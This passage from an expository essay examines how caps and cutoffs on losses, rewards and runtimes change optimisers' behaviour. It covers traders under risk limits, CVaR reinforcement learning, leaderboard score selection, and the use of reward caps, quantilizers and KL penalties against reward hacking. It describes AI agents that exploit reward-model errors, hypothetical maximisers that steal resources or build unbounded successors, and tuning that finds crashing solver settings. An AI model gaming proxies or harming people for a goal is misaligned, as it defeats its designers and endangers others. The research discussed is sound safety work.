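|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,450 | −50 | 100 | 40.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14,950 | −50 | 100 | 36.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 149,950 | −50 | 100 | 31.4 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1.5 billion | −50 | 100 | −0.6 |

The expected loss is about 1.5 in every row. But the market pays a trader about 6 times that amount to take on the loss in the top row, and 34 times in the bottom row. The rarest bet has a negative price, so even a trader with no money could take it. By making the loss even rarer and larger, the trader could gain 500 or 5,000 instead of 50.

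A trader who bears no losses prefers each row to the one above, because the bet costs less and succeeds slightly more often. A trader who minds losses in proportion to their square root has the same preference, because the probability of the loss multiplied by the square root of its size falls from 0.038 at odds of 1 in 1,000 to 0.004 at 1 in 100,000.

The market assumptions are least believable in the bottom row. If the figures are in thousands of dollars, the trader is promising to cover a loss of $1.5 trillion, and nobody would pay for that promise. In the top row, the loss is only $1.45 million, which a bank could cover.

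Chen and colleagues remove the unlimited losses by studying a firm with limited liability whose wealth can never fall below zero. In this model, VaR and expected-shortfall limits make default less likely if they are strict enough, but both lead to the same investments. If the firm owes 100 and is going to default anyway, its owners gain nothing from having 60 left instead of zero, so they trade away the 60 in those conditions for more profit in better ones. Either limit makes them do this in fewer conditions, but creditors still get nothing when the firm defaults.

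Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, drop the assumption that the trader can buy every payoff. They trace the problem to the fact that doubling a position doubles its expected shortfall. If a position costs nothing, has an expected shortfall of zero or less, and has some chance of a profit, a trader can buy a million copies at no cost and still have an expected shortfall of at most zero. They prove that the limit fails to restrain a trader who isn't liable for losses exactly when such a position exists.

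How likely an expected-shortfall limit is to fail depends on the market. If all returns are normally distributed, a 99% limit fails only when investments have expected returns that exceed the interest rate by at least 2.67 times their standard deviation, which Armstrong and Brigo call unrealistic for periods of a year or less. In a complete market, it fails when a $1 payout in some outcome costs at least 100 times that outcome's probability.

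They also tested options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the result depended heavily on how they estimated the probabilities. Two plausible models, one fitted to past share prices and the other to option prices, allowed extreme movements fairly often. Under both, an expected-shortfall limit failed even when it covered only a very small share of the worst cases. A bank that relies on such a limit therefore has to know how likely a crash is, which is hard to learn from the few crashes on record.

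### Limits on expected utility and continuous limits

Armstrong and Brigo propose that risk managers limit expected utility instead, using a utility function in which each further unit of loss counts for more than the one before. If the manager penalises the square of each loss, the average penalty is about 2,100 when the bet loses once in 1,000 times, 22,000 when it loses once in 10,000, and 225,000 when it loses once in 100,000. A fixed limit on this average would stop the trader from making the loss ever rarer and larger.

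They prove that limits of this type restrain a trader with limited liability in the Black–Scholes market. Their 2020 paper extends the result to markets with a finite number of assets, where the limit works unless traders can make a riskless profit without investing any money. The limit still depends on the manager's estimates, so it doesn't penalize a crash to which the manager's model assigns zero probability.

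Another reply is that banks usually monitor a trader's positions at least daily, rather than checking the risk only once. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, model a manager who continuously calculates VaR or expected shortfall over a short horizon, assuming the trader's holdings stay the same.

Such a limit can work if the trader can buy only shares and bonds. To produce a bet with a fixed gain and a rare huge loss, the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares. Near the end of the period, if the share price is close to the level that separates gain from loss, a tiny price movement decides the result. To reproduce the bet at that point, the trader needs an enormous holding, which the continuous limit forbids.

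The limit works only if the share's expected return above interest, divided by its volatility, is below a threshold. For a 99% expected-shortfall limit over 30 trading days, the threshold is about 7.7. The share in the table has a ratio of 0.6, so a permitted loss of 1 million allows a holding of at most 4.7 million. Changing the permitted loss does not change the threshold, so for a share with a ratio above it, a manager would have to shorten the period or count a smaller percentage of outcomes as the worst cases.

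The size of the permitted loss still affects how much harm the trader can do. In a numerical example, Armstrong and colleagues found that a cautious manager did slightly better when the trader could take a small risk than when the trader could take none. Once the permitted loss exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred no trading.

Even continuous limits may fail if the trader can buy options directly. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the trader could then keep replacing one bet on a rare disaster with another while satisfying the limit at every moment. A limit that restrains a trader in shares might therefore not restrain one in derivatives.

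### Agents trained on their worst outcomes

Developers of robots and self-driving cars may care more about the worst episodes than about the average. They can train an agent to maximise its average return (total reward) in, say, the worst 5% of episodes. Researchers in the field call this average CVaR, and it is the same as expected shortfall but with gains in place of losses. Training on it can ignore successes, so the problem is at the opposite end of the distribution from the trader's.

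A common method collects a batch of N episodes and learns only from the αN with the lowest returns. It weights each of these by R − q, where R is the episode's return and q is the batch's α-quantile. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, the agent learns from 20 and discards 380. If those 20 all have the same return, R equals q in each, so every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success".

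One example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points, for an average loss of 6.4 points per crossing. The short path still has a higher average return than the long path, but its worst cases are worse.

The common method never learned to take the long path. At times during training, the agent took it in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target in all the worst episodes, and each had a return of −32.

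More training would hardly help. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a share β of a policy's episodes have the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With β at 25%, α at 5% and 400 episodes per batch, this is less than one in ten million even after a million updates.

Their own method starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%. On its own, this taught the agent to take the short path, because early training rewarded a good average. When they also made guards more common and raised the penalty for meeting one during training, the agent learned to take the long path. In a driving simulation, the method reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. But developers can use it only if they control some of the training conditions.

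### Learning from every episode

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes and caps their returns instead, so that a return R counts as min(R, C), where C is the cap. This replaces a truncated signal with a censored one. If the cap is −4, a successful episode with a return of 2 counts as −4, and a failed one with a return of −32 still counts as −32. The agent can then learn that success is better than failure, even though all successes above the cap count the same.

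The cap also has a value at which nothing is lost. Take the policy with the best possible average in its worst 5% of episodes, and set C to that policy's 5% quantile. Its capped average is

0.05 × (average of its worst 5%) + 0.95 × C,

because every other episode reaches the cap. No policy can have a better average in its worst 5%, and no capped return can exceed C, so this policy also has the highest possible capped average. Any policy that ties with it must be equally good in the worst 5%.

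The developer doesn't know C in advance, so Mead and colleagues estimate it during training by moving the cap a little towards the current policy's 5% quantile after each update. Early on, that quantile may be the return for complete failure. A cap there would make all episodes count the same, and the agent would again learn nothing. To prevent this, they also set a minimum cap, usually slightly above the return the agent would get by doing nothing.

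Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the maze, in which the agent kept losing points after the 32nd step, and trained each method six times. With return capping, the agent learned the long path every time. With the common method, it never reached the target. With a stronger version of the common method, which used a more modern learning algorithm, it learned the long path twice and the short path once, and failed to reach the target three times. In a driving task, return capping did about as well as the stronger version, although Mead and colleagues left two failed runs of the stronger version, out of eight, out of the main comparison.

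The minimum cap affected the results more than the proof might suggest. In the maze, setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the agent settled on the short path and never found the long one. A lower minimum worked better. Mead and colleagues suggest that it made the agent indifferent to path length at first, so it explored more. In a simulated moon landing, the do-nothing minimum did not work reliably, so they first had to train another agent to maximize average return, which took 400,000 extra steps, and base the minimum on its results.

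Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the successful episodes in another way. The average return in the worst 10% of episodes equals the average of the quantiles from 0% to 10%. Unlike the average of the worst episodes, a quantile can be learned step by step. The method predicts the quantiles of the future return in each situation, then compares them with the reward received and the predictions for the next situation. Every episode, including the successful ones, improves these predictions. Luo and Delage add a term based on these quantiles to the common method. In theory, this addition leaves the goal unchanged.

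The agent was not trained on a single quantile because a quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. An agent that maximised its 10% quantile could accept a 9% chance of a catastrophe, just as a trader under a 99% value-at-risk (VaR) limit could accept a 0.9% chance of one.

Luo and Delage compared the methods in a maze, a moon landing and a pole-balancing task, with ten runs of each. In all three tasks, the agent could enter a region with very unpredictable rewards or avoid it. Return capping and the new method both earned high returns, but only the new method consistently learned to avoid the risky region. In the moon landing, only the new method learned to land on the safe side almost every time.

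Return capping did worse here than in the work of Mead and colleagues, partly because Luo and Delage used a simpler learning algorithm for nearly all the methods to make the comparison fairer. The moon-landing task also differed, because Mead and colleagues had added a 70-point bonus to the risky side, which cautious policies gave up, whereas Luo and Delage added only noise that averaged zero. Nobody has yet proved that the quantile part of the new method always converges to the best policy. Developers can reduce its weight to zero during training, but the remaining training then relies on the common method alone.

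### Reporting the best of many scores

A developer who tests a model several times and publishes only the best score is reporting the upper end of the distribution. If ten equally good models get scores that differ only by normally distributed noise, the best score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above it, and the best of 27 about 2.0. If the standard deviation is 10 points and every model's true score is 1,200, the developer can expect to report about 1,215 after ten tests.

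When the model variants differ in true quality, part of the best one's advantage is real. Suppose the true scores of ten variants and the noise in measuring them each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores have a standard deviation of 14.1, and the highest is about 22 points above the mean. About 11 of those points come from the variant being better and 11 from luck. Testing the chosen variant again would, on average, remove the part due to luck.

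Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could select scores in this way on Chatbot Arena, an influential website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They report that the site let a few providers test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points.

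Luck in the voting could explain only a small part of such a gain. If each variant took part in 3,000 contests, the noise in its rating would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of ten equally good variants would gain about 10 points by chance. A gain of 100 points requires real differences in how much voters like the variants. Choosing the best variant is ordinary product development if the company then releases it. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

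Repeated testing also gives a company more of the site's questions and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received 30% combined. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high rating may therefore partly reflect a model's familiarity with what the site's visitors ask and prefer.

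LMArena, which runs the site, replied that all providers may submit models for testing, and that if one provider chooses to test more, this does not mean LMArena treats the others unfairly. But equal access would not remove the bias, because a provider that tested 27 variants would still have an advantage over one that tested a single model.

Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to voters less often than rival models. They disclose this, and that they submitted private variants themselves to measure the advantage.

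### Success in the best of several attempts

Some tests of language models count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model with a 30% chance on every task | Model that always solves 60% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 60% |
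| Best of three | 66% | 60% |
| Best of ten | 97% | 60% |
| All ten attempts correct | 0.0006% | 60% |

The right measure depends on how people use the model. If a program can check each answer, as when software must pass a set of tests, ten attempts from the first model are more useful. If nobody can tell which of the ten answers is correct, picking one at random gives only a 30% chance of being right, so the second model is better.

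A developer can also train a model for best-of-k success by rewarding a group of k attempts when at least one is correct. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small increase in p raises the group's probability of success by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With ten attempts, this factor is 9.1 for a task the model solves 1% of the time, 0.4 at 30%, and 0.003 at 60%. Training therefore concentrates on tasks the model almost never solves.

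It also rewards variety. Suppose exactly one of two methods works on each problem, and the model can't tell which. If it makes two attempts with the same method, it solves half the problems. If it tries each method once, it solves all of them, although half of its attempts still fail. Failed attempts don't lower the model's score as long as one succeeds, much as the trader doesn't pay for losses, and this can be useful when a model needs to explore. But if users will see only one answer, the model still needs to improve on the tasks it solves 60% of the time, and the developer has almost stopped training it to do so.

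## Whether a capped reward makes an agent safer

An agent that searches through many actions for the highest reward finds some that score well only because the proxy is wrong, just as the best of many test scores usually reflects luck as well as skill. A cap might make the agent safer, because no error in the proxy could then raise an action's reward above the cap.

The argument has three premises:

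1. In the ordinary range of scores, the proxy follows what the designer wants fairly well.
2. Scores beyond that range are mostly errors.
3. An agent that gains nothing beyond the range will not take extreme actions.

If all three are true, a cap at the edge of the range costs the designer little and prevents the worst errors.

### Where the proxy goes wrong

Suppose a developer trains a language model with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. One answer in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the reward model give it a score of 20. Every other answer gets a score equal to its true quality, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of a million answers, about 32 deserve a score above 4, while 1,000 contain the phrase, so about 97% of the scores above 4 are errors.

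A cap of 3 reduces the reward for using the phrase from 20 to 3. But only about one honest answer in 740 earns that much, so a model that can use the phrase every time still gets more reward by using it. A cap removes the gain from exploiting a reward error only if honest work reaches the cap about as reliably as the exploit does.

Extreme scores can also be real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades shares, which can make huge gains or losses. If its designer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to take these extremes into account, much as the clipped Atari agent undervalued ghosts.

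Proxy errors can also occur well inside the ordinary range. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small calculation that limits how far a method can search instead of capping its reward. Ordinary behaviour has a true reward of 0.31. With one proxy, the limited search reached a true reward of 0.60, while a more flexible method rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as it optimised harder. With another proxy, whose errors lay close to ordinary behaviour, the limited search chose a policy with a true reward of only 0.04. The proxy scored that policy at 0.87, so a cap above 0.87 would have made no difference.

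*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A limit is most useful in the second case, if the designer can place it near the turning point. In the third case, it might stop the agent when the true reward is lowest. Designers who can't measure the true reward often don't know which case they face.

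### An agent that keeps checking

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the third premise. An AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips may not stop when it reaches a million. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly or that its memories are accurate, so it may always expect more from continuing than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to the book, makes the same point with ten paperclips. The danger is that the AI would use ever more resources to become certain.

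If the AI earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability that it has succeeded. A recount that raises this probability from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 0.0009 to its expected reward, and another that raises it to 99.999% adds 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If the reward is for making at least a million items, the AI also has a reason to make extra. If the counting error has a standard deviation of 50,000, a count of exactly a million gives the AI a 50% chance of having made enough, while a count of 1.1 million gives it a 98% chance.

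A designer could penalize effort. If each recount reduced the reward by 0.0005, the AI would do the first one and skip the second. But the designer would have to set a penalty for every way of becoming more certain, including ones nobody has thought of.

Another solution is satisficing, which lets the agent accept any plan whose expected reward is high enough. An AI that needs only a 99% chance of success has no reason to recount when it is already 99.9% sure of success, but satisficing doesn't rule out recounting. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a satisficing agent might build another agent that pursues the goal without limit, since this can be a very effective way to meet the requirement.

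A cap also limits the agent's reward but not the damage it does to earn it. Suppose the AI needs wire, and has a 99.9% chance of success if it buys the wire and a 99.95% chance if it strips it from the neighbours' houses. An agent that maximises its expected capped reward steals the wire, because this raises its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. A satisficing agent may do either. The third premise is therefore true only in the narrow sense that the agent earns no extra reward for making a billion paperclips. It may still take extreme measures to ensure that it makes a million.

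Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a softer cap, in which companies train AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Like the compressed Atari scores, this would discourage gambling for more, but the AI would still have a reason to protect what it had.

### A bounded reward that agents failed to learn from

Even when a capped reward favours the right behaviour, an agent may not learn it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a small simulated world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point. The agents also had three "needs": to see new views, pick things up and open doors. They lost points as these needs grew over time and earned points for reducing them.

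At each step, this second reward was the fall in the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the sum started at 0.75. Over an episode, the rewards added up to the starting sum minus the final one, so no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all the needs to zero. With this action, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that reached the goal and earned more than the 0.75 available to an agent that failed, so the reward did not favour giving up. The best policy in these tests was to reset the needs once or twice and still reach the goal, but the trained agents acted almost at random.

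One possible reason is that resetting the needs removed the reward for useful steps. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions resets its needs about every seven steps. At the slowest growth rate tested with the reset action, a need reaches only about 0.04 in that time, so picking up the key earns about 0.002 points instead of 0.25.

The agents solved the task in every run when each reset carried a penalty of 0.1 points, but in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty was 0.01, even though the cap worked exactly as predicted mathematically. However, these experiments used small simulated worlds, and a different learning algorithm might have done better.

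### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer addresses the agent's indifference to harm by keeping the agent close to ordinary behaviour. The designer starts with a distribution γ of ordinary actions, such as what people do when given the task. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is under γ. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

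A quantilizer takes an action a with probability at most γ(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour, provided harm is never negative. Suppose people steal the wire in one of every 10,000 jobs and each theft does $1 million of damage, which averages $100 per job. A 0.1-quantilizer steals in at most one job in 1,000, so its average damage is at most $1,000 per job. If stealing is the surest way to get the wire, a maximiser steals every time and does $1 million of damage per job.

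MIRI points out that a quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under γ. Of all the strategies that limit expected harm in this way, quantilization gives the highest expected proxy score.

The guarantee gets weaker as q gets smaller. If people achieve some result once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to achieve it regularly, and its expected harm could then be a million times that of ordinary behaviour. The guarantee also gets weaker over repeated choices, since a 0.1-quantilizer that makes six in a row may follow a particular harmful sequence up to a million times as often as people do. Designers also need a suitable γ, and someone replying in the comments on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

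*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a version of reward capping for agents that sometimes observe a false reward. The agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is at least some level δ. If 5 of 100 such states are corrupt and have a true reward of zero, the agent's average true reward is still at least 0.95δ. An agent that maximises observed reward might choose a corrupt state and earn no true reward.

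Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. He splits the true value of an action into the proxy reward and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k across the human demonstrations, a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. With k at 2 and q at 0.1, the average hidden loss is at most 20. The guarantee fails if the hidden part can be arbitrarily large and either positive or negative, because large hidden gains in some demonstrations could then offset disasters in others, and the quantilizer might copy mostly the disasters.

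Carey then tested quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games. He trained each quantilizer to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores, and compared it with an agent that imitated all the recordings and a learning agent that maximised the proxy. In one game, the goal was to move a one-legged robot forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward, and the learning agent leaned until it fell over.

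The quantilizers avoided the gaming and beat the maximising agents in all three games, but they often did not improve on the people they copied. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, and only when they imitated the top 1% of recordings. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The number of recordings may have mattered, because the top 1% was about 38 recordings for the robot but only about 4 for a pinball game.

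### When a penalty for drifting isn't enough

Developers who train language models with a reward model also try to keep them close to ordinary behaviour. They usually subtract a penalty β × KL from the reward. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities P have moved from the starting model's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum is over all possible answers y. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

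Kwa and colleagues asked whether the penalty is enough when the reward model makes errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true quality and X is the error. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, errors are heavy-tailed if this probability is 1/t³ but not if it is e^(−t).

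The table shows a model that gives answers with a mistakenly very high score t just often enough to raise its average reward by 10. The last two columns give its KL divergence from the starting model if the starting model produces such an answer with probability 1/t³ or e^(−t).

| Mistaken score | How often the trained model earns it | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL, light tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
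| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can keep the same gain while the penalty shrinks towards zero, by making the errors it exploits ever rarer and larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then earn any average reward with almost no penalty, even though their answers are no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the average quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

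A cap on the reward for each answer prevents the catastrophe. If no answer can earn more than 10, the mistaken answers in the top row add at most 0.1 to the average, and those in the other rows add even less. Capping only the average would not work, because all three policies in the table would still earn their full gain of 10, and the penalty would favour the one with the rarest and largest errors.

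Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by another language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although the larger reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible text, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

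Light tails don't make a reward model safe to optimise either, because its errors may depend on an answer's quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the reward model scores answers of every quality correctly on average, but its scores for middling answers vary widely. Middling answers therefore get most of the highest scores. The researchers suggest that such dependence could explain why quality fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments.

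### How a cap and a penalty work together

A cap gives stronger protection when the developer combines it with the KL penalty. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the best policy makes no answer more than e^(B/β) times as likely as it was before training. If B/β is 3, the limit is about 20 times, the same limit as for a quantilizer that chooses from the top 5%.

With β at 1 and no cap, the best policy uses the phrase that earns 20 points in practically every answer, and average quality stays at its original value of 0. With a cap of 3, it uses the phrase in about 1.2% of answers, and average quality rises to almost 1. The cap alone would not achieve this, because a model without the penalty could still use the phrase in every answer.

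In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on the KL divergence itself and ask how a developer should assign rewards within the bounds. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. With these values as rewards and β at 1, the trained model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise that to 69%.

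They prove that the best bounded reward generally gives the maximum to answers above a quality threshold and nothing to answers below it. In their tests, this approach won or tied at least 66% of comparisons on average against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge. But they assume that the developer knows what the user values. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bad answer just above the threshold, that answer earns the full reward.

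### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several bounded rewards in practice. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards. Their own method, PAR, replaces the reward r with

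1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model. This curve is steepest when the two scores are equal and flattens towards 1 as the trained model pulls ahead. Increasing the lead from 0 to 2 points raises the reward by 0.38, while increasing it from 4 to 6 raises it by only 0.016.

The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, after an adjustment for length.

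| Reward | Win rate | Average length, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Training on the unchanged reward ruined the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote a meaningless string of technical and poetic words. In a separate experiment, when asked to compare prices in the Caribbean and Las Vegas, the model praised the Caribbean's beaches at length.

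The clipped reward failed just as badly, probably because its limits moved. As the model learned to earn higher scores, the running average rose and the upper limit rose with it. When Fu and colleagues used a fixed ceiling instead, the win rate improved.

They also found direct support for the first two premises of the argument for caps. The reward model's scores can be converted into a predicted probability that people prefer the trained model's answer. These predictions tracked the actual win rate up to about 80% but became less reliable above that. A reward that flattens at high scores therefore gives the model less reason to seek scores in the unreliable range.

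PAR also prevented collapses in other models. With PPO and the unchanged reward, the larger Gemma2-9B ended up with a win rate of zero, while PAR kept it stable. But PAR improved the best version of a model only slightly. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the right moment could do almost as well, so PAR's main benefit was making the timing less important. With Qwen3-4B, which did not collapse with the unchanged reward, the bounded reward made little difference.

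The bound was less effective with GRPO, which has no critic. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on the unchanged reward, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR, it still fell to about 62%. A method that learns directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, reached about 74%.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to keeping the critic stable, which would explain the weaker effect. Another reason may be that GRPO divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation. Suppose a group has two answers that score 4 and 6 points above the starting model. PAR gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.998, but GRPO turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as it would with the original scores. A hard cap at 4 would give both answers the same reward, so training would not favor the one with the more extreme score.

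## Ways to make outcomes past the cutoff count

A designer who can't remove a cutoff can assign a value to outcomes past it, keep rewarding differences among those outcomes, or record outcomes for longer.

### Scoring runs that did not finish

People who compare solvers, which are programs for hard logical and mathematical problems, often assign a value to unfinished runs. In one standard problem, SAT, the solver must determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Some formulas would take a solver centuries, so competition organisers stop each run at a time limit and have to decide how to score the stopped runs.

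*ParamILS* (2014), which Frank Hutter and colleagues first published in 2009, describes a program that tunes a solver's settings automatically. In early experiments they minimised the median runtime, which doesn't depend on how slow the slowest runs are, and the resulting settings ran out of time on a large share of the problems, though always less than half. They therefore minimised the penalised average runtime (PAR), which counts a run stopped at the time limit as p times that limit, and set p to 10 (PAR10).

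Suppose the limit is 300 seconds. Solver A finishes nine of ten problems in 100 seconds each, and solver B finishes eight of the ten in 10 seconds each.

| Value of a stopped run | A's average | B's average | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 100 | 10 | B |
| 300 seconds (the limit) | 120 | 68 | B |
| 600 seconds (PAR2) | 150 | 128 | B |
| 3,000 seconds (PAR10) | 390 | 608 | A |

The ranking reverses when the factor passes about 2.7. Hutter and colleagues give no reason for choosing ten, and the 2021 SAT Competition used a factor of two, which would favour B. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden call the factor arbitrary in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022). They also point out that a solver's penalised score can improve just because the organisers raise the limit. If B's two stopped runs needed 400 seconds each, a limit of 500 seconds would cut its PAR10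 score from 608 to 88.

### What the factor should be

Graham and colleagues start from what an answer is worth to the user. In one of their examples, the user pays α for each second of computing and receives v for an answer. A run that finishes after t seconds earns v − αt, and a run stopped at the limit κ loses ακ. Scoring each stopped run as κ seconds, as in the second row of the table, is the same as setting v to zero. Graham and colleagues call this assumption ridiculous, since nobody would run a solver whose answers were worth nothing.

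In the same example, a factor of k is right when v = (k − 1)ακ, because the difference between solving a problem instantly and failing to solve it, v + ακ, is then k times the cost of a full run. With a limit of 300 seconds, PAR10 therefore suits a user who values an answer at 2,700 seconds of computing, or 45 minutes. A solves one more problem than B but takes 520 seconds longer in total (1,200 seconds against 680), so A is the better choice for anyone who values an answer at more than 520 seconds of computing.

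Other users pay nothing for computing but may have to stop without warning. If their available time averages 60 seconds and is equally likely to run out at any moment, an answer that takes t seconds arrives in time with probability e^(−t/60). B then answers about 68% of problems in time and A about 17%, ignoring the tiny chance that a stopped run would have been useful.

When an answer that takes more than 180 seconds has at most a 5% chance of being useful to the user, stopping runs at 180 seconds does little harm, because it hardly matters how much longer they would have taken. Graham and colleagues proved that 666 runs with this limit are enough to estimate any solver's score to within 0.1, with 95% probability. The average runtime has no such guarantee, because one extremely long run can change it by any amount.

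These choices also matter for real solvers. Graham and colleagues ranked the entrants in one track of the 2021 SAT Competition by several such measures of value, and each measure gave a different top three. They also chose the best of 972 settings for the solver minisat under each of four measures. In the worst case, choosing by the wrong measure gave a user only 63% of the value of the best setting.

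A large penalty also makes scores noisier. In the example of A and B, one more stopped run adds about 290 seconds to a PAR10 score. That is more than the 218-second difference between the two solvers' scores, so ten problems are too few to choose between them.

### Fast crashes and wrong answers

A penalty for stopped runs makes other ways of ending a run more attractive. If nobody checked the answers, B could reduce its PAR10 score from 608 to 10 by quickly giving wrong answers to the two problems it can't solve. Similarly, heavily penalising a language model's over-length answers can favour short wrong ones.

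*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes how a tuning program that simply minimises runtime and doesn't recognise crashes typically finds settings that make the solver crash quickly. Some solvers also had bugs that made them report negative runtimes.

In 2012 the researchers tuned Glucose, a leading SAT solver, and soon found settings that seemed to set a new record on industrial problems. They checked with Glucose's developers and learned that the settings triggered a bug, which made the solver report that some formulas had no solution when they did. The researchers later repeated the tuning 12 times and scored the results with and without checking the solver's answers. The tuned solver seemed to keep improving when its answers weren't checked, but its score with checking eventually rose to 3,000, the worst possible value.

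Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running every solver inside a separate program that measures the time, enforces the limit, checks the answers and gives crashes the worst score. The program can easily check a claimed solution to a SAT problem by putting the values into the formula. A claim that no solution exists needs a proof, which other tools can verify. A heavy penalty for unfinished cases is riskier for tasks without a reliable check.

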